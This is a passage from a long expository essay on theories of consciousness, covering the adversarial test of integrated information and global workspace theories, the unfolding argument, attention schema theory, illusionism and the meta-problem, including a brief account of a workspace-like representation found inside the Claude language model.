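The experiment that set off the 2023 quarrel over integrated information theory (IIT) tested it against its main rival, global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT). Supporters of both theories agreed beforehand what each predicted, and neutral researchers then recorded the brain activity of 256 people. Some of each theory's predictions held and others failed, and neither side abandoned its theory. Several researchers have argued that such experiments can't test the central claim of any theory of consciousness, because experimenters can observe only brains, behaviour and reports.

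### Competition, ignition and broadcast

In 1988 the psychologist Bernard Baars suggested that the brain contains many specialised processors, such as those that recognise faces, parse sentences or keep us upright. They work quickly, in parallel and without our awareness. He thought consciousness lets them share information, so that together they can handle new tasks. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux later proposed how networks of neurons might do this. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) summarises the theory.

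In global workspace theory, pieces of information compete to enter the workspace, which can hold only one at a time. This is why people concentrating on one thing can fail to notice someone in a gorilla suit.

The winner then *ignites*. Neurons with long connections, which are densest in the prefrontal cortex (at the front of the brain) and a few other regions, amplify the brain's response to an image, and the amplified signals strengthen it further. About a quarter of a second after the image appears, activity jumps to a high level across much of the brain. If the first response is too weak, it dies away within the specialised areas.

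A simple feedback loop shows why intermediate responses are rare. Suppose that on each pass, activity above 10 units grows by half, up to a ceiling of 100, and activity below 10 halves. Activity that starts at 11 reaches the ceiling in six passes, while activity that starts at 9 falls to about 0.1. Global workspace theory therefore predicts that a very faint image, shown repeatedly, will sometimes produce a large response and sometimes almost none, and experimenters have found this pattern.

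Finally, the workspace *broadcasts* the information so that every processor can use it, including those that produce speech. This is why people can report what they are conscious of.

Global workspace theory also explains some differences between conscious and unconscious brains. Suppose a listener repeatedly hears four identical tones followed by a different one. The brain reacts to the different tone even in sleep or coma, because it differs from the tone before it. If one sequence instead ends with a fifth identical tone, only a conscious brain reacts to the break in the pattern. Detecting the break requires a model of the whole sequence, and according to the theory, the brain needs the workspace to keep information active long enough to build that model.

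### An answer in terms of function

GNWT describes a mechanism for sharing information. Dehaene and Naccache add that entering the workspace is what we call being conscious of something, "nothing more, nothing less". On their view, GNWT doesn't need a law to connect broadcasting with experience, because they are the same thing. They take being conscious of a face to be having information about it in the workspace, much as being a gene is storing and transmitting hereditary information.

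They expect that the hard problem "will dissipate" once scientists have explained in enough detail how the brain processes conscious information. If they are right, a complete account of the mechanism would leave nothing about consciousness unexplained. They suspect that people who insist that something further, such as qualia, needs explaining still hold a kind of dualism or vitalism.

This forecast about what people will stop finding puzzling is hard to test, since a supporter can always tell someone who is still puzzled to wait for more details. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige, 2026), a review of how researchers test theories of consciousness, points out that a theory of when information becomes available explains access. Its success is not direct evidence about experience. As an explanation of the availability of information, GNWT meets all four conditions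 for a well-formed explanation. As an explanation of experience, it meets the third only for someone who already accepts that experience is the availability of information.

### An experiment designed by opponents

Researchers have seldom compared the two theories. *Comparing theories of consciousness* (Del Pin, Skóra and colleagues, 2021) found about 3,300 publications from 2010 to 2020 that mentioned at least one, but only 251 that mentioned both. "We are not incentivized to kill our own ideas," the neuroscientist Lucia Melloni told Zimmer. In 2018 she and others began planning an *adversarial collaboration*, in which supporters of rival theories and neutral researchers design an experiment together. They called themselves the Cogitate Consortium.

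*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Dehaene, Tononi, Koch and Chalmers are among its many authors, but only neutral teams collected and analysed the data. The consortium thought the core of either theory would be difficult to test directly, so it tested their claims about the brain. Tononi's side expects the system with the highest phi to lie mainly at the back of the cortex, while Dehaene's side gives the prefrontal cortex a leading role in the workspace.

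The researchers used three recording methods:

- Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow and shows fairly precisely where the brain is active, in 120 people.
- Magnetoencephalography (MEG), which picks up the brain's magnetic fields and shows precisely when it is active, in 102 people.
- Electrodes inside the skulls of 34 patients with epilepsy, which are precise about both place and time but cover only some areas.

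They tuned their analyses on a third of the fMRI and MEG data that passed quality checks and tested the predictions on the rest.

Participants watched a series of faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes. Each appeared for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, facing left, right or forwards. In each block of trials participants looked for two targets, such as one particular face and one particular object. In a block with those targets, the letters didn't matter to the task, though participants saw them clearly.

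These irrelevant images were important because participants didn't have to report them. Earlier studies often compared images that people reported seeing with images they reported missing, so some of the difference may have come from deciding and reporting. For example, when each eye sees a different picture, what people see switches back and forth, and Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige cite a study in which frontal activity tracked the reporting, not the switches. But if participants report nothing, experimenters can't be sure what they saw. The consortium therefore gave a surprise memory test in a separate experiment, which confirmed that people were conscious of the irrelevant images.

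### What passed and what failed

| | IIT's supporters predicted | GNWT's supporters predicted | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Where the brain holds information about the image | Mostly at the back, with nothing added by the prefrontal cortex | In the prefrontal cortex too | Both areas distinguished faces from objects, but only the back clearly showed which way a face pointed |
| What happens while the image stays on the screen | Activity at the back lasts as long as the image | The prefrontal cortex ignites when the image appears and again when it disappears | 25 of 657 electrodes at the back tracked the duration, and none of 655 prefrontal electrodes showed both ignitions |
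| Which areas synchronise | Areas at the back, for as long as the image lasts | The prefrontal cortex and areas for faces or objects, briefly | Neither, on the agreed measure |

To test the first prediction, the researchers trained a program on brain activity from one task and had it identify, from activity during the other task, whether a person was seeing a face or an object. The program was right more than 95% of the time with electrodes at the back of the brain and about 70% of the time with prefrontal electrodes, compared with 50% for random guessing, which was consistent with both theories' predictions.

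The program was also tested on which way a face pointed, where random guessing would be right a third of the time. It was about 95% accurate using electrodes at the back of the brain, but no better than chance using prefrontal ones. With MEG, accuracy for the prefrontal cortex was 35%, and even that signal may have leaked from elsewhere. The prefrontal cortex also held no detectable information about which particular face or object was on the screen. Participants could see all these things, so the information should have been there if the prefrontal cortex broadcasts everything we are conscious of.

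The result for the second prediction was worse for GNWT. When a face vanishes and leaves a blank screen, the viewer's experience changes, so the workspace should update. Of the 123 prefrontal electrodes that responded when an image appeared, none responded again at the predicted time after it disappeared. The equipment is unlikely to be the reason, since ten electrodes in visual areas responded to both the appearance and the disappearance.

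IIT narrowly passed the second test by the agreed criteria. Of 53 electrodes at the back of the brain that responded mainly to faces, eight stayed active for as long as the face was shown. Information about which way the face pointed faded after half a second, even when the face remained in view.

IIT failed the third test. Areas that respond to faces or objects synchronised with the first visual areas only briefly, and at lower frequencies than its supporters had predicted. IIT holds that an experience is identical to a structure of parts affecting one another, so one would expect those parts to stay in step for as long as the experience lasts. GNWT also failed on the measure agreed in advance, but the researchers added an exploratory measure and with it found the brief link to the prefrontal cortex that GNWT predicts.

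### The theorists' replies

Ferrante and colleagues gave no overall verdict and invited readers to weigh the evidence. IIT's supporters replied that the results favoured their general claim that the back of the cortex is enough for consciousness. They suggested several reasons why the third prediction failed. Only 12 electrodes lay in the first visual areas, against 472 in the prefrontal cortex, and the team had not followed the agreed method for choosing which electrodes to include. Tiny eye movements may also have shifted the image onto different neurons after half a second. They granted that they might have predicted the wrong range of frequencies.

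When the consortium first announced its results, in 2023, Dehaene said that this round of the project had limitations and that he expected further tests to support the role of the prefrontal cortex. In their 2026 commentary, he and Naccache call the brain signatures of conscious access "now well established" and don't cite the experiment.

The sceptics were not persuaded either. Hakwan Lau, a neuroscientist with a theory of his own, had reviewed the paper for *Nature* and complained that the consortium hadn't specified precisely enough where in the brain it would test each prediction. The psychologist Joel Snyder told Zimmer that other theories could have generated the same predictions. This is partly true, since some versions of higher-order thought theory also place the contents of visual experience in the prefrontal cortex, so the missing information counts against them as well. Svet and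 Perera Molligoda Arachchige conclude that such a test is evidence against "a class of prediction" rather than a theory.

A failed prediction never refutes a theory by itself. Del Pin and colleagues give the example of someone who sees water boil at 90 °C. Most people would ask about the altitude and the thermometer rather than give up the belief that water boils at 100 °C. Similarly, a supporter of GNWT can keep the workspace and move it out of the prefrontal cortex, and a supporter of IIT can keep phi and change the frequency. Ferrante and colleagues foresaw this and followed the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who judged theories over a long series of tests. A theory that keeps adjusting after each failure and never predicts anything new does badly by that standard, but one experiment can't show whether a theory is doing this.

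More tests are coming. The consortium devised two experiments, according to *An open multi-center MEG-EEG dataset for studying conscious visual perception*, and the 2025 paper reports one of them. In *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) plan to compare the theories in monkeys and mice, where researchers can record from single neurons more widely than in people.

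*Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* describes a test of a more distinctive prediction. The blind spot is the patch of the eye with no receptors, where the optic nerve leaves. IIT implies that differences in how neurons are connected should distort people's experience of space there, even if the neurons are inactive. This prediction is more central to the theory than what the 2025 experiment tested. But if people judge distances differently across the blind spot, something in their brain activity must differ too. The experiment can therefore test whether connections affect people's judgments, but not whether connections between inactive neurons can change an experience without changing any judgment.

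### A workspace without a brain

If GNWT is about a function, a machine could have a workspace too. In 2026 Gurnee, Lindsey and colleagues, researchers at the AI company Anthropic, looked inside its language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for representations that the model was ready to put into words. These made up a small part of its internal activity, but Dehaene and Naccache report that they did much of what a workspace does. For example, the researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced its internal representation of "Spanish" with "French". When asked, Claude said the passage was in French and gave "Bonjour" as that language's word for "hello", but it went on writing in Spanish. Routine processing had carried on without the workspace, as we would expect from GNWT.

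Dehaene and Naccache call the finding a landmark. They are cautious about comparing Claude with a person, since it has no body, no lasting memory of its conversations and no activity of its own between inputs. But they expect some critics to treat the result as a refutation of GNWT, on the grounds that Claude has a workspace and obviously has no experience. Others could take it as evidence that Claude does have experience. Further study of Claude's workspace wouldn't settle this, because the two sides could agree on everything about how it works. The same difficulty arose with the grid that IIT counts as conscious.

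Another difference, which matters especially to IIT, is that the brain's workspace sustains information by sending signals round in loops, whereas Claude passes each step through its layers in one direction. Dehaene and Naccache call this a key difference, though they add that the succession of layers could mimic how activity in the brain's workspace unfolds over time. The best-known argument against IIT also depends on replacing loops with layers.

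### The unfolding argument

In a *recurrent* network, signals can travel in loops, so a unit's activity can later affect that same unit. In a *feedforward* network, signals run only from input to output. According to IIT, the unity of experience means that the parts of a conscious system affect one another in both directions, which requires loops. In this theory, a purely feedforward network therefore has a phi of zero and no experience.

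In 2019 Doerig and colleagues argued that any recurrent network has a feedforward equivalent with the same inputs and outputs. *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (Hanson and Walker, 2020) explains the argument and builds an example.

A single unit with a loop can control a push-button lamp by remembering whether the lamp is on and reversing its own state at each push. A twin without a loop needs three units in a row to handle three pushes. The first unit responds to the first push and passes its state to the second, which reverses that state if there is a second push and passes the result to the third. The third unit does the same for the third push and controls the lamp. The lamp ends up on or off exactly as before, but no signal ever returns to an earlier unit. A thousand pushes would need a thousand units, so the twin of a human brain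 would be enormous. It would say everything the person says, including "I can see a red face", but according to IIT only the person would be conscious.

To remove the twin's size as a possible relevant difference, Hanson and Walker design two circuits of the same size for a tollbooth that opens after eight quarters. Each has three on–off units, which together have 2³ = 8 states, enough to count from zero to seven coins. The eighth coin returns the circuit to its starting state and lifts the barrier.

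The circuits differ in which state stands for which number of coins. In ordinary binary counting, the first unit flips with every coin, the second flips if the first is on, and the third flips if both of the others are on. The third unit therefore never affects the first two, and the second never affects the first. Hanson and Walker designed one circuit with this one-way influence, and its phi was zero. For the other, they matched states to numbers at random, which produced feedback and a phi above zero. The two tollbooths have the same number of units and treat drivers the same way, but according to IIT only one of them is conscious.

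### Refuted or untestable

Kleiner and Hoel generalised the argument in 2021. In an experiment on consciousness, the theory predicts what someone experiences from what is going on inside them, and the experimenter infers it from something else, usually what they report. If the prediction and the inference disagree, the theory has failed. Kleiner and Hoel considered what happens if we replace the person with a different system that gives the same reports.

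Suppose we replace one system with another that gives the same reports, and the theory's prediction changes. The experimenter's inference stays the same because it is based on the reports, so the theory must be wrong about at least one of the systems. We can conclude this without running an experiment, as long as such a replacement is possible.

Suppose instead that replacing a system with another that gives the same reports could never change the theory's prediction. Then the prediction depends only on the reports. The experimenter also uses those reports to infer what the system experiences, so the prediction and the inference can't conflict, and no experiment could count against the theory.

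IIT seems to be in the first position. GNWT may be too, since it also names an inner mechanism, and a machine with no workspace could in principle give a person's answers from a gigantic table of stored replies. A theorist could avoid the first position by counting anything that gives the right answers as conscious, but would then be in the second.

Experimenters don't infer experience from reports alone, though both halves of the argument depend on their doing so. If a recording plays the words "I'm in pain", nobody concludes that the loudspeaker is in pain, because we know how it produces the words. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige mention two replies of this kind to the unfolding argument. One rejects its behaviourist assumption that only outward behaviour counts as evidence, and the other finds a hidden premise in it about brain states.

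Hanson and Walker accept that experimenters might use evidence about a system's inner workings, but choosing the wrong evidence brings back the second problem. Someone who looks for feedback to decide whether the tollbooth is conscious is using the same feature on which IIT bases its prediction, so the test can't prove IIT wrong. They also accuse IIT's supporters of inconsistency for trusting reports and behaviour in the laboratory but not in a feedforward twin.

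The charge is less serious than it sounds. We have reason to trust other people's reports, though not the twin's, because other people's brains are very like our own and each of us knows that our own reports usually come with experience. Researchers can therefore use reports to test theories in human beings, as they did in the 2025 experiment. Human brains can also supply evidence that doesn't depend on what someone says at the time, such as the difference between the cortex and the cerebellum. But if the twin is too unlike us for its reports to count against IIT, it is also too unlike us for experiments on human beings to show much about whether it is conscious.

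### If physics already explains the data

Kleiner and Hartmann (2021), in *The Closure of the Physical, Consciousness and Scientific Practice*, make a broader argument. It applies to any theory that leaves physical events just as natural science describes them, as Chalmers's laws do and most theories of consciousness are meant to.

Scientists have to store or transmit their results before they can compare them, and the data they compare are determined by physical events. A hard disk stores data as a pattern of tiny magnetised regions, and a spoken report consists of changes in air pressure. If two theories of consciousness both include everything natural science implies about physical events, they must make the same predictions about how the regions of the disk end up magnetised. They therefore predict the same result for every possible experiment, so no experiment can favour one over the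 other. This is also true of experiments that record what people say about their own experience, because their words are physical events too.

The consortium's work was still useful. Dehaene's side predicted a second ignition in the prefrontal cortex, which is a claim about physical events that neuroscientists can't check by working from physics. If the prediction is false, the version of GNWT that includes it doesn't accept everything natural science implies, so Kleiner and Hartmann's argument doesn't apply to it. Experiments can therefore eliminate theories that get the brain wrong, but they can't decide between two theories that get every physical fact right and disagree only about which of those facts come with experience.

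Kleiner and Hartmann conclude that it is unscientific to assume that a theory of consciousness must leave physical events unchanged. A theory on which experience changes what neurons do would make different predictions from its rivals. But such a theory requires a gap in the physical causes of behaviour, and the case against such a gap has grown stronger as scientists have learned how neurons work.

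The alternative is to choose between the surviving theories on other grounds, such as simplicity. A theory could agree with IIT about everything except that it counts nothing made in a factory as conscious. It would fit the evidence from human brains just as well, but few people would take it seriously, because the exception is arbitrary. Simplicity is less helpful for choosing between IIT and GNWT. IIT applies one rule to everything in the universe, but that rule implies that some grids of logic gates are conscious. GNWT doesn't imply this, but it doesn't specify how many processors information must reach before it counts as broadcast, or what counts as a processor in something that isn't a brain.

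## Explaining why we think we are conscious: attention schema theory and illusionism

Even if experiments can't settle which physical processes come with experience, they can help show why people talk about experience as they do. People say that they have an inner life, that they can't fully put it into words, and that no description of neurons seems to capture it. Some researchers want to explain what in the brain makes people say these things instead.

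*Illusionism* is the view that explaining why we think we are conscious would leave nothing else to explain, because experience as we usually conceive of it only seems to exist. Michael Graziano's attention schema theory (AST) proposes a mechanism that would produce this illusion.

### Jake and the Sun

Schurger and Graziano take astronomy as their model. The Sun appears to cross the sky every day, and Copernicus explained this by the Earth's rotation. His theory also explains why people believed that the Sun moved and the Earth did not. Someone at the equator travels east at about 1,670 kilometres an hour, but so do the ground, the air and everything nearby. The motion is so steady that nobody feels it, so the Sun seems to move instead.

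They imagine ancient scholars debating how the Sun's fire goes out in the west each evening and is lit again in the east. One of them, Jake, proposes that the fire never goes out and that the Earth blocks it at night. The others could accuse Jake of cheating, since he hasn't explained the relighting. But he is right, and they would never have found the answer if they had insisted on explaining the relighting.

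The story shows that a theorist may change what a theory has to explain, but not that every such change is a good one. Jake can justify his change because his theory accounts for everything the scholars had observed, including the dark nights and the sunrise in the east. Similarly, an illusionist who says that we are mistaken about experience must also explain why it seems to us the particular way it does.

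### From an apple to a claim

Suppose Bob looks at an apple and says it is red. *Illusionism Big and Small* (Graziano, 2024) traces how this happens. Light from the apple reaches Bob's eyes, and his visual system builds a *model* of the apple, which is information about its shape, colour and position. The model influences brain areas that process concepts, and these influence the areas that control speech. The model is a simplification. The apple reflects a complicated mixture of wavelengths, which Bob's brain reduces to a single colour.

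Now Bob adds that he has an experience of the apple. Graziano argues that Bob needs information to make this claim too. Blood flows through Bob's brain in an intricate pattern, but he can't report it because his brain doesn't represent the pattern in a form he can think or talk about. In the same way, just having an experience wouldn't enable Bob to say that he has one. His brain must contain a model that describes him as having one, and the scientific question is what real thing that model describes.

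The brain's model of the body, the *body schema*, shows how one might find out what a model in the brain represents. With his eyes shut, Bob can say that his arm is raised. He can't say anything about its blood vessels, because the schema leaves them out, and if he lost the arm he might go on feeling it. We can still tell that the schema represents his arm, because what he describes resembles an arm and nearly always moves when the arm does.

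AST treats our belief in experience in the same way:

1. Attention is a physical process. Signals in the brain compete, and the winners grow stronger and have more effect on what the brain does next.
2. The brain controls its attention, and any controller works better with a model of what it controls. The brain therefore builds a simplified model of its own attention, the *attention schema*.
3. The schema leaves out neurons and synapses, which the brain doesn't need to keep track of. It depicts only a mind taking vivid hold of something, with no physical parts.
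4. When Bob introspects, this model is all he has to go on. He therefore believes, and says, that he has an inner awareness that isn't physical.

None of these steps involves experience. In higher-order thought theory, representing oneself as being in a state makes the state conscious, whereas in AST the representation only leads Bob to believe that he is conscious.

Graziano thinks other theories neglect how experience leads to speech. If broadcasting information produced a feeling, the feeling would then have to affect Bob's neurons in the right way for him to report it, and nobody has found neurons that detect feelings. This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks the feeling is something extra that the brain process produces. It is less of a problem for Dehaene and Naccache, who think that being conscious of the apple is simply having it in the workspace, since the workspace affects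 speech. But they still have to explain why Bob mentions his experience as well as the apple. Graziano suggests that the workspace might also hold a simplified model of itself.

### The evidence for an attention schema

People are nearly always aware of what they attend to, but in experiments an image can draw someone's attention even though the person reports not seeing it. Graziano and Webb (2015), in *The attention schema theory*, count this in the theory's favour, since any model can fail to match what it represents. This support is weak, because they would also have counted a perfect match between attention and awareness in its favour.

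Experiments cited by Schurger and Graziano provide better evidence. When people aren't aware of an image, they can't deliberately suppress, sustain or shift their attention to it. AST predicts this, because someone without a working model of their attention should control it badly, and the experiments could have come out otherwise. But global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT) would lead us to expect much the same, since information that hasn't reached the workspace can't guide deliberate action.

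In 2016 Graziano and his colleagues also scanned people's brains during a visual task, comparing trials in which they reported being aware of what was shown with trials in which they didn't. Awareness was associated with activity in networks that overlap the temporoparietal junction, a region above and behind the ear. Morales and colleagues objected that attention had not been fully matched between the two conditions, so the activity might reflect attention. Graziano replied in *The temporoparietal junction and awareness* (2018). He agreed that attention behaves differently without awareness, but argued that its level can be roughly equal and that any remaining difference probably doesn't explain the result. Matching attention fully is hard because, if AST is true, removing awareness should itself disturb attention.

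The region may also be doing something else. Geng and Vossel (2013), in *Re-evaluating the role of TPJ in attentional control*, concluded that "contextual updating", roughly revising one's picture of a situation as things change, describes the region's role well in many kinds of task. Becoming aware of an image could easily prompt such a revision. Graziano now says his argument doesn't depend on the location, so a different result there would not have refuted it either.

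Graziano's laboratory reported that when people see someone gazing at an unstable object, they seem to judge it as if the gaze exerted a slight force on it. Graziano proposes that we unconsciously model other people's attention as a kind of fluid that flows out of their eyes. *The Radically Embodied Conscious Cybernetic Bayesian Brain* instead explains the finding by how perception prepares us to act on objects, and suggests variations on the experiment that might tell the two explanations apart. If Graziano is right, the imagined force should always push the object away from the person looking.

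These experiments provide reasonable but inconclusive evidence that the brain models attention. They don't test whether that model is why people believe they have experiences.

### The meta-problem

In *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers (2018) defines the *meta-problem* as the task of explaining why we think there is a hard problem. He counts it among the easy problems, and requires a solution that doesn't mention consciousness. If we answered that people say "I can't see how consciousness could be physical" because they notice that their experience is puzzling, we would have to explain experience first.

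Chalmers thinks people who believe in experience also need to explain why we think we are conscious. Whatever mechanism gives rise to experience should help explain what we say about it, since otherwise it would be strange that our descriptions fit. Integrated information theory does badly here, because a system with a phi of zero could say everything a conscious person says. GNWT does better, since people can report only what their brains make widely available, but it doesn't explain why they find experience puzzling.

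AST is a direct attempt to solve the meta-problem, but Chalmers finds a gap between the third and fourth steps, because a model can leave out physical parts without representing them as absent. He borrows an example from the philosopher David Armstrong, a fairground illusion in which a cloth hides a woman's head and she looks headless. Usually, when something blocks our view of a person's head, the person doesn't look headless to us. Similarly, most people don't know how the processes in their computers work, but those processes don't strike them as non-physical.

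He also points out that our brains must represent our beliefs as well as our experiences. Someone can report believing that Canberra is in Australia without knowing anything about the neurons involved, and hardly anyone finds this belief deeply mysterious. If simplified self-models were enough to produce the sense of mystery, beliefs should produce it too.

AST meets the first, second and fourth conditions for a well-formed explanation, because it has a definite target and a definite process, and experiments could count against it. It meets the third only in part. If the process is real, we should expect Bob to claim to have an awareness whose workings he can't describe. It is less clear that we should expect him to keep insisting, after a course in neuroscience, that no workings could explain it.

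Chalmers sketches a fuller answer that starts from colour. The visual system has to track which surfaces are alike without access to their physics, so it labels them with simple qualities such as red. A robot that monitored its own seeing might use the same shortcut, representing itself as simply *aware* of red when it actually stood in a complicated causal relation to a surface. It would then seem to itself to be in direct contact with a simple quality. Chalmers admits that this is closer to a careful description of what needs explaining than to an explanation.

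It is also uncertain how many people hold the belief that needs explaining. Chalmers assumes that most people do, or are at least disposed to, but *Do people think consciousness poses a hard problem?* stresses how little research supports him. In one earlier study, ordinary people were much more willing to say that a robot could see red than that it could feel pain, which suggests that, unlike philosophers, they don't group seeing and pain together as "experience". *No Problem* (2019) extends that study across cultures and challenges the assumption that people in general think there is a problem. This matters for AST because an attention schema should be much the same in everyone. Graziano can reply that people may find their own pain private and hard to describe without having any general concept of experience.

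### A brain that guesses

In 2019 Andy Clark, Karl Friston and Sam Wilkinson proposed another solution, based on the idea that the brain constantly infers the causes of the signals it receives. Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025), in *Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, summarise it before offering their own.

On this account, the brain reaches conclusions at several levels. Some, such as "red" or "pain", lie between the raw signals and full descriptions of what is out there. The brain treats these as nearly certain, because an animal that paused to doubt the red of a predator's beak might not survive. Conclusions at higher levels are less certain. A person who is sure of seeing red can still wonder whether the cause is a tomato, a white ball under a red lamp or a dream. Because the red stays the same whichever cause the person considers, the person concludes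 that it is something in its own right, known for certain whatever the world is like, and begins to wonder what it could be, although the red is also something the brain has inferred.

This account handles Chalmers's example of belief better than AST does. The belief that Canberra is in Australia is a conclusion about the world, which we can revise like any other. Nothing about it stays fixed while we vary the explanation, so it gives us no reason to suspect a special inner quality. The account is still only an outline, because being certain of something and unable to analyse it further doesn't obviously lead to the thought that it isn't physical.

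Fernando and colleagues object that this kind of explanation leaves out other people. They cite Oliver Sacks's description of Joseph, a deaf boy who had no language until he was eleven. He could draw and play noughts and crosses, and his brain was presumably making inferences like anyone else's, but he couldn't grasp what a question was, let alone wonder about qualia. They propose that people badly want others to understand them, and that words can't carry enough information. They put the flow of signals from the eye to the brain at about 10 million bits a second. An adult reads about 238 words a minute, or four words a second, which at six characters to a word and eight bits to a character is about 190 bits a second, more than 50,000 times less. On their account, we keep trying and failing to convey exactly how things feel, and conclude that feelings are beyond explanation.

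That may be why we call experience indescribable, but it doesn't solve the hard problem. Nobody could describe every movement of a waterfall in words, yet we don't infer that waterfalls are non-physical. Fernando and colleagues are not illusionists either. They think that judging something to be pink is necessary but not sufficient for experiencing it as pink. So one can try to solve the meta-problem while holding that there is more to experience than the judgement.

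### Frankish's case for illusionism

The philosopher Keith Frankish (2016), in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*, argues that illusionism best explains why experience seems so odd. He draws an analogy with someone who appears to move objects by thought alone. We could accept that they do and revise physics, accept it and look for a known force that explains it, such as magnetism, or suspect a trick and find out how it works. Chalmers takes the first approach to experience, most physicalists take the second, and Frankish recommends the third.

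Frankish compares belief in non-physical experience to belief in UFOs. If we can fully explain why people believe in UFOs by causes that have nothing to do with UFOs, their belief gives us no reason to think that UFOs exist. Many people who think experience is non-physical accept that brain processes are enough to explain everything we say about it. A zombie, physically identical to us but without experience, would say the same things with the same conviction. If so, he argues, our conviction is no evidence that we have non-physical experience.

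Chalmers replies that a physicist could in principle explain someone's belief in a table by listing particles and forces, without mentioning a table. This doesn't cast doubt on the table's existence, because the particles make up the table and the table causes the belief. An explanation undermines a belief only if it leaves no role for the thing believed in. This is a good reply for anyone who thinks that experience is a brain process, or that it underlies one. But if experience has no effects, our descriptions of it seem to be right only by luck, and Chalmers admits to some discomfort about this.

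*Weak* illusionists think experience is real but lacks some features it seems to have, such as being non-physical. *Strong* illusionists, including Frankish, deny that there is anything it is like to taste coffee, in the sense the hard problem requires. They still think introspection responds to something real in the brain, but misrepresents it.

Graziano prefers the word "caricature" to "illusion". He compares our idea of experience to a photograph of a house that someone has photocopied until it is barely recognisable. The house is real, but it doesn't have the copy's small size or smudged edges. Chalmers classes him as a weak illusionist. But the real things in AST are attention and the brain's model of it, so it is hard to see what Graziano keeps that Frankish gives up.

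Chalmers and Frankish agree that only strong illusionism would remove the hard problem. Someone who takes no position on whether experience is physical can still ask why there is something it is like to see an apple.

### Can it merely seem that I am in pain?

Many people think strong illusionism contradicts itself, because seeming to have an experience is already an experience. A stick in water can look bent without being bent, but John Searle wrote that with consciousness "the existence of the appearance is the reality".

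Frankish replies that "seeming" has two meanings. It can mean having a certain feel, in which case the objection is true by definition. Or it can mean that the brain represents something as being so, which leads the person to judge that it is. A faulty calculator can represent 7 × 8 as 54 without feeling anything. Illusionists mean the second, that we judge ourselves to have experiences, and judgements can be false.

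We sometimes misjudge our own experience. Most people would say that they see a whole page of print clearly, but a reader who keeps their eyes fixed on one word can't make out the words a few centimetres away. They never had the detailed experience they thought they had. Chalmers, who is not an illusionist, uses this kind of case to argue for the coherence of strong illusionism, which holds that we make this kind of mistake about all experience.

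He thinks it is false, though, because people sometimes feel pain, and if strong illusionism is true, nobody does. An illusionist can say that our brains register damage, evaluate it as bad and make us try to stop it, but has to deny that this hurts in the sense in which it seems obvious to us that it hurts.

Frankish answers that our reports of pain are evidence, but scientists may reinterpret any report in light of a good theory. We would need some contact with our experience that involves no causal process to rule out error, since causal processes can go wrong. Even that contact could never make our thoughts or words about experience certain, because the brain has to represent a thing before we can think or talk about it.

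This is a good argument against infallibility, but Chalmers needs only to be surer that people feel pain than he is of any philosophical argument that they don't. The illusionist can point out that the theory predicts he will say this. But we would also expect him to say it if people do feel pain, so his saying it isn't evidence for either side.

### Why this illusion is hard to believe in

People easily accept that some other things are illusions. Most adults believe that the Sun doesn't move round us, and many accept that colours as we see them aren't in the objects themselves, but very few can believe that they have never felt pain. The philosopher François Kammerer has pressed illusionists to explain this difference, a challenge Chalmers calls the *resistance problem*.

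Kammerer's own explanation of why illusionism is hard to accept is based on our concept of an illusion. We think of an illusion of water as a state that affects us just as seeing water would, when there is no water. An illusion of experience would then have to affect us just as an experience would, which includes giving us an experience, so the idea sounds like a contradiction. But Chalmers notes that people are just as unwilling to accept the plain statement that they have no experiences, which doesn't use the word "illusion".

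Another suggestion, which Frankish takes from Derk Pereboom, is that we can't check introspection from outside. Someone who doubts their eyes can use a ruler or walk round to the other side, but we have no second way of looking at how our own pain feels. That would explain why we don't discover the mistake, but not why we have such trouble even supposing that there is one. Someone without a ruler can easily suppose that two lines that look unequal are equal.

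The comparison with Copernicus is weakest here. People who learn that the Earth turns can imagine watching it from space and work out how the Sun would look to someone standing on it. The sunrise still looks the same to them, but they understand why. Copernicus could take for granted that things looked some way to people and explain why they looked that way, whereas a strong illusionist has to explain how things look without assuming that they look any way at all, except in the sense that we judge them to. Nobody has yet described the brain from a point of view that makes this as easy to understand as the sunrise.

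### What each side would count as success

Realists and illusionists both want a detailed account of the mechanism that leads people to say what they say about experience. Chalmers would like researchers to test proposals on people and in computer models, and both sides could agree that a proposal had passed. They would still disagree about whether any work remained. "Realists say yes, illusionists no," as Frankish put it in a line quoted in Closer to Truth's *meta problem of consciousness*.

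White (2021), in *The Hard Problem Isn't Getting Any Easier*, doubts that explaining why people find experience puzzling would help to settle which position on the hard problem is correct. He argues that every main position can explain the puzzlement in its own way, and that we have no way to tell which explanation is correct. A dualist, for example, can accept attention schema theory's full account of attention and add that experience accompanies attention by law.

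Frankish (2016), in *Not Disillusioned*, would judge illusionism by its results. He grants that we have a powerful feeling that experience is real, but thinks it rational to distrust that feeling for now and see whether the research it discourages proves fruitful. This is a fair test of a research programme, but it isn't clear that it would test illusionism itself, because the same findings about attention and self-models would be just as useful to someone who thinks experience is real.

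In *Interview with Daniel Dennett*, Shevlin asked Dennett in 2019 whether the problem of consciousness would ever be settled. Dennett predicted "a whimper" and not a bang. He thought people would gradually stop asking what consciousness is as their curiosity was satisfied, as biologists have largely stopped asking for a definition of life. But people can also lose interest in a question that nobody has answered, as Chomsky thinks physicists did with gravity. If everyone stopped asking about experience, Dennett would take it as a sign that the problem had gone, but Chalmers could say that people had only stopped thinking about it.

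## Published lists of requirements for a theory

Realists and illusionists disagree about when consciousness would be fully explained, but they might still agree on some of what a good theory has to do. Several researchers have tried to list these requirements, and their lists differ a good deal. These lists are the most direct attempts to specify a theory of consciousness before anyone has a satisfactory one. In 2025, Mudrik and colleagues still counted what any theory must do among the field's core questions.

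### The hard criteria

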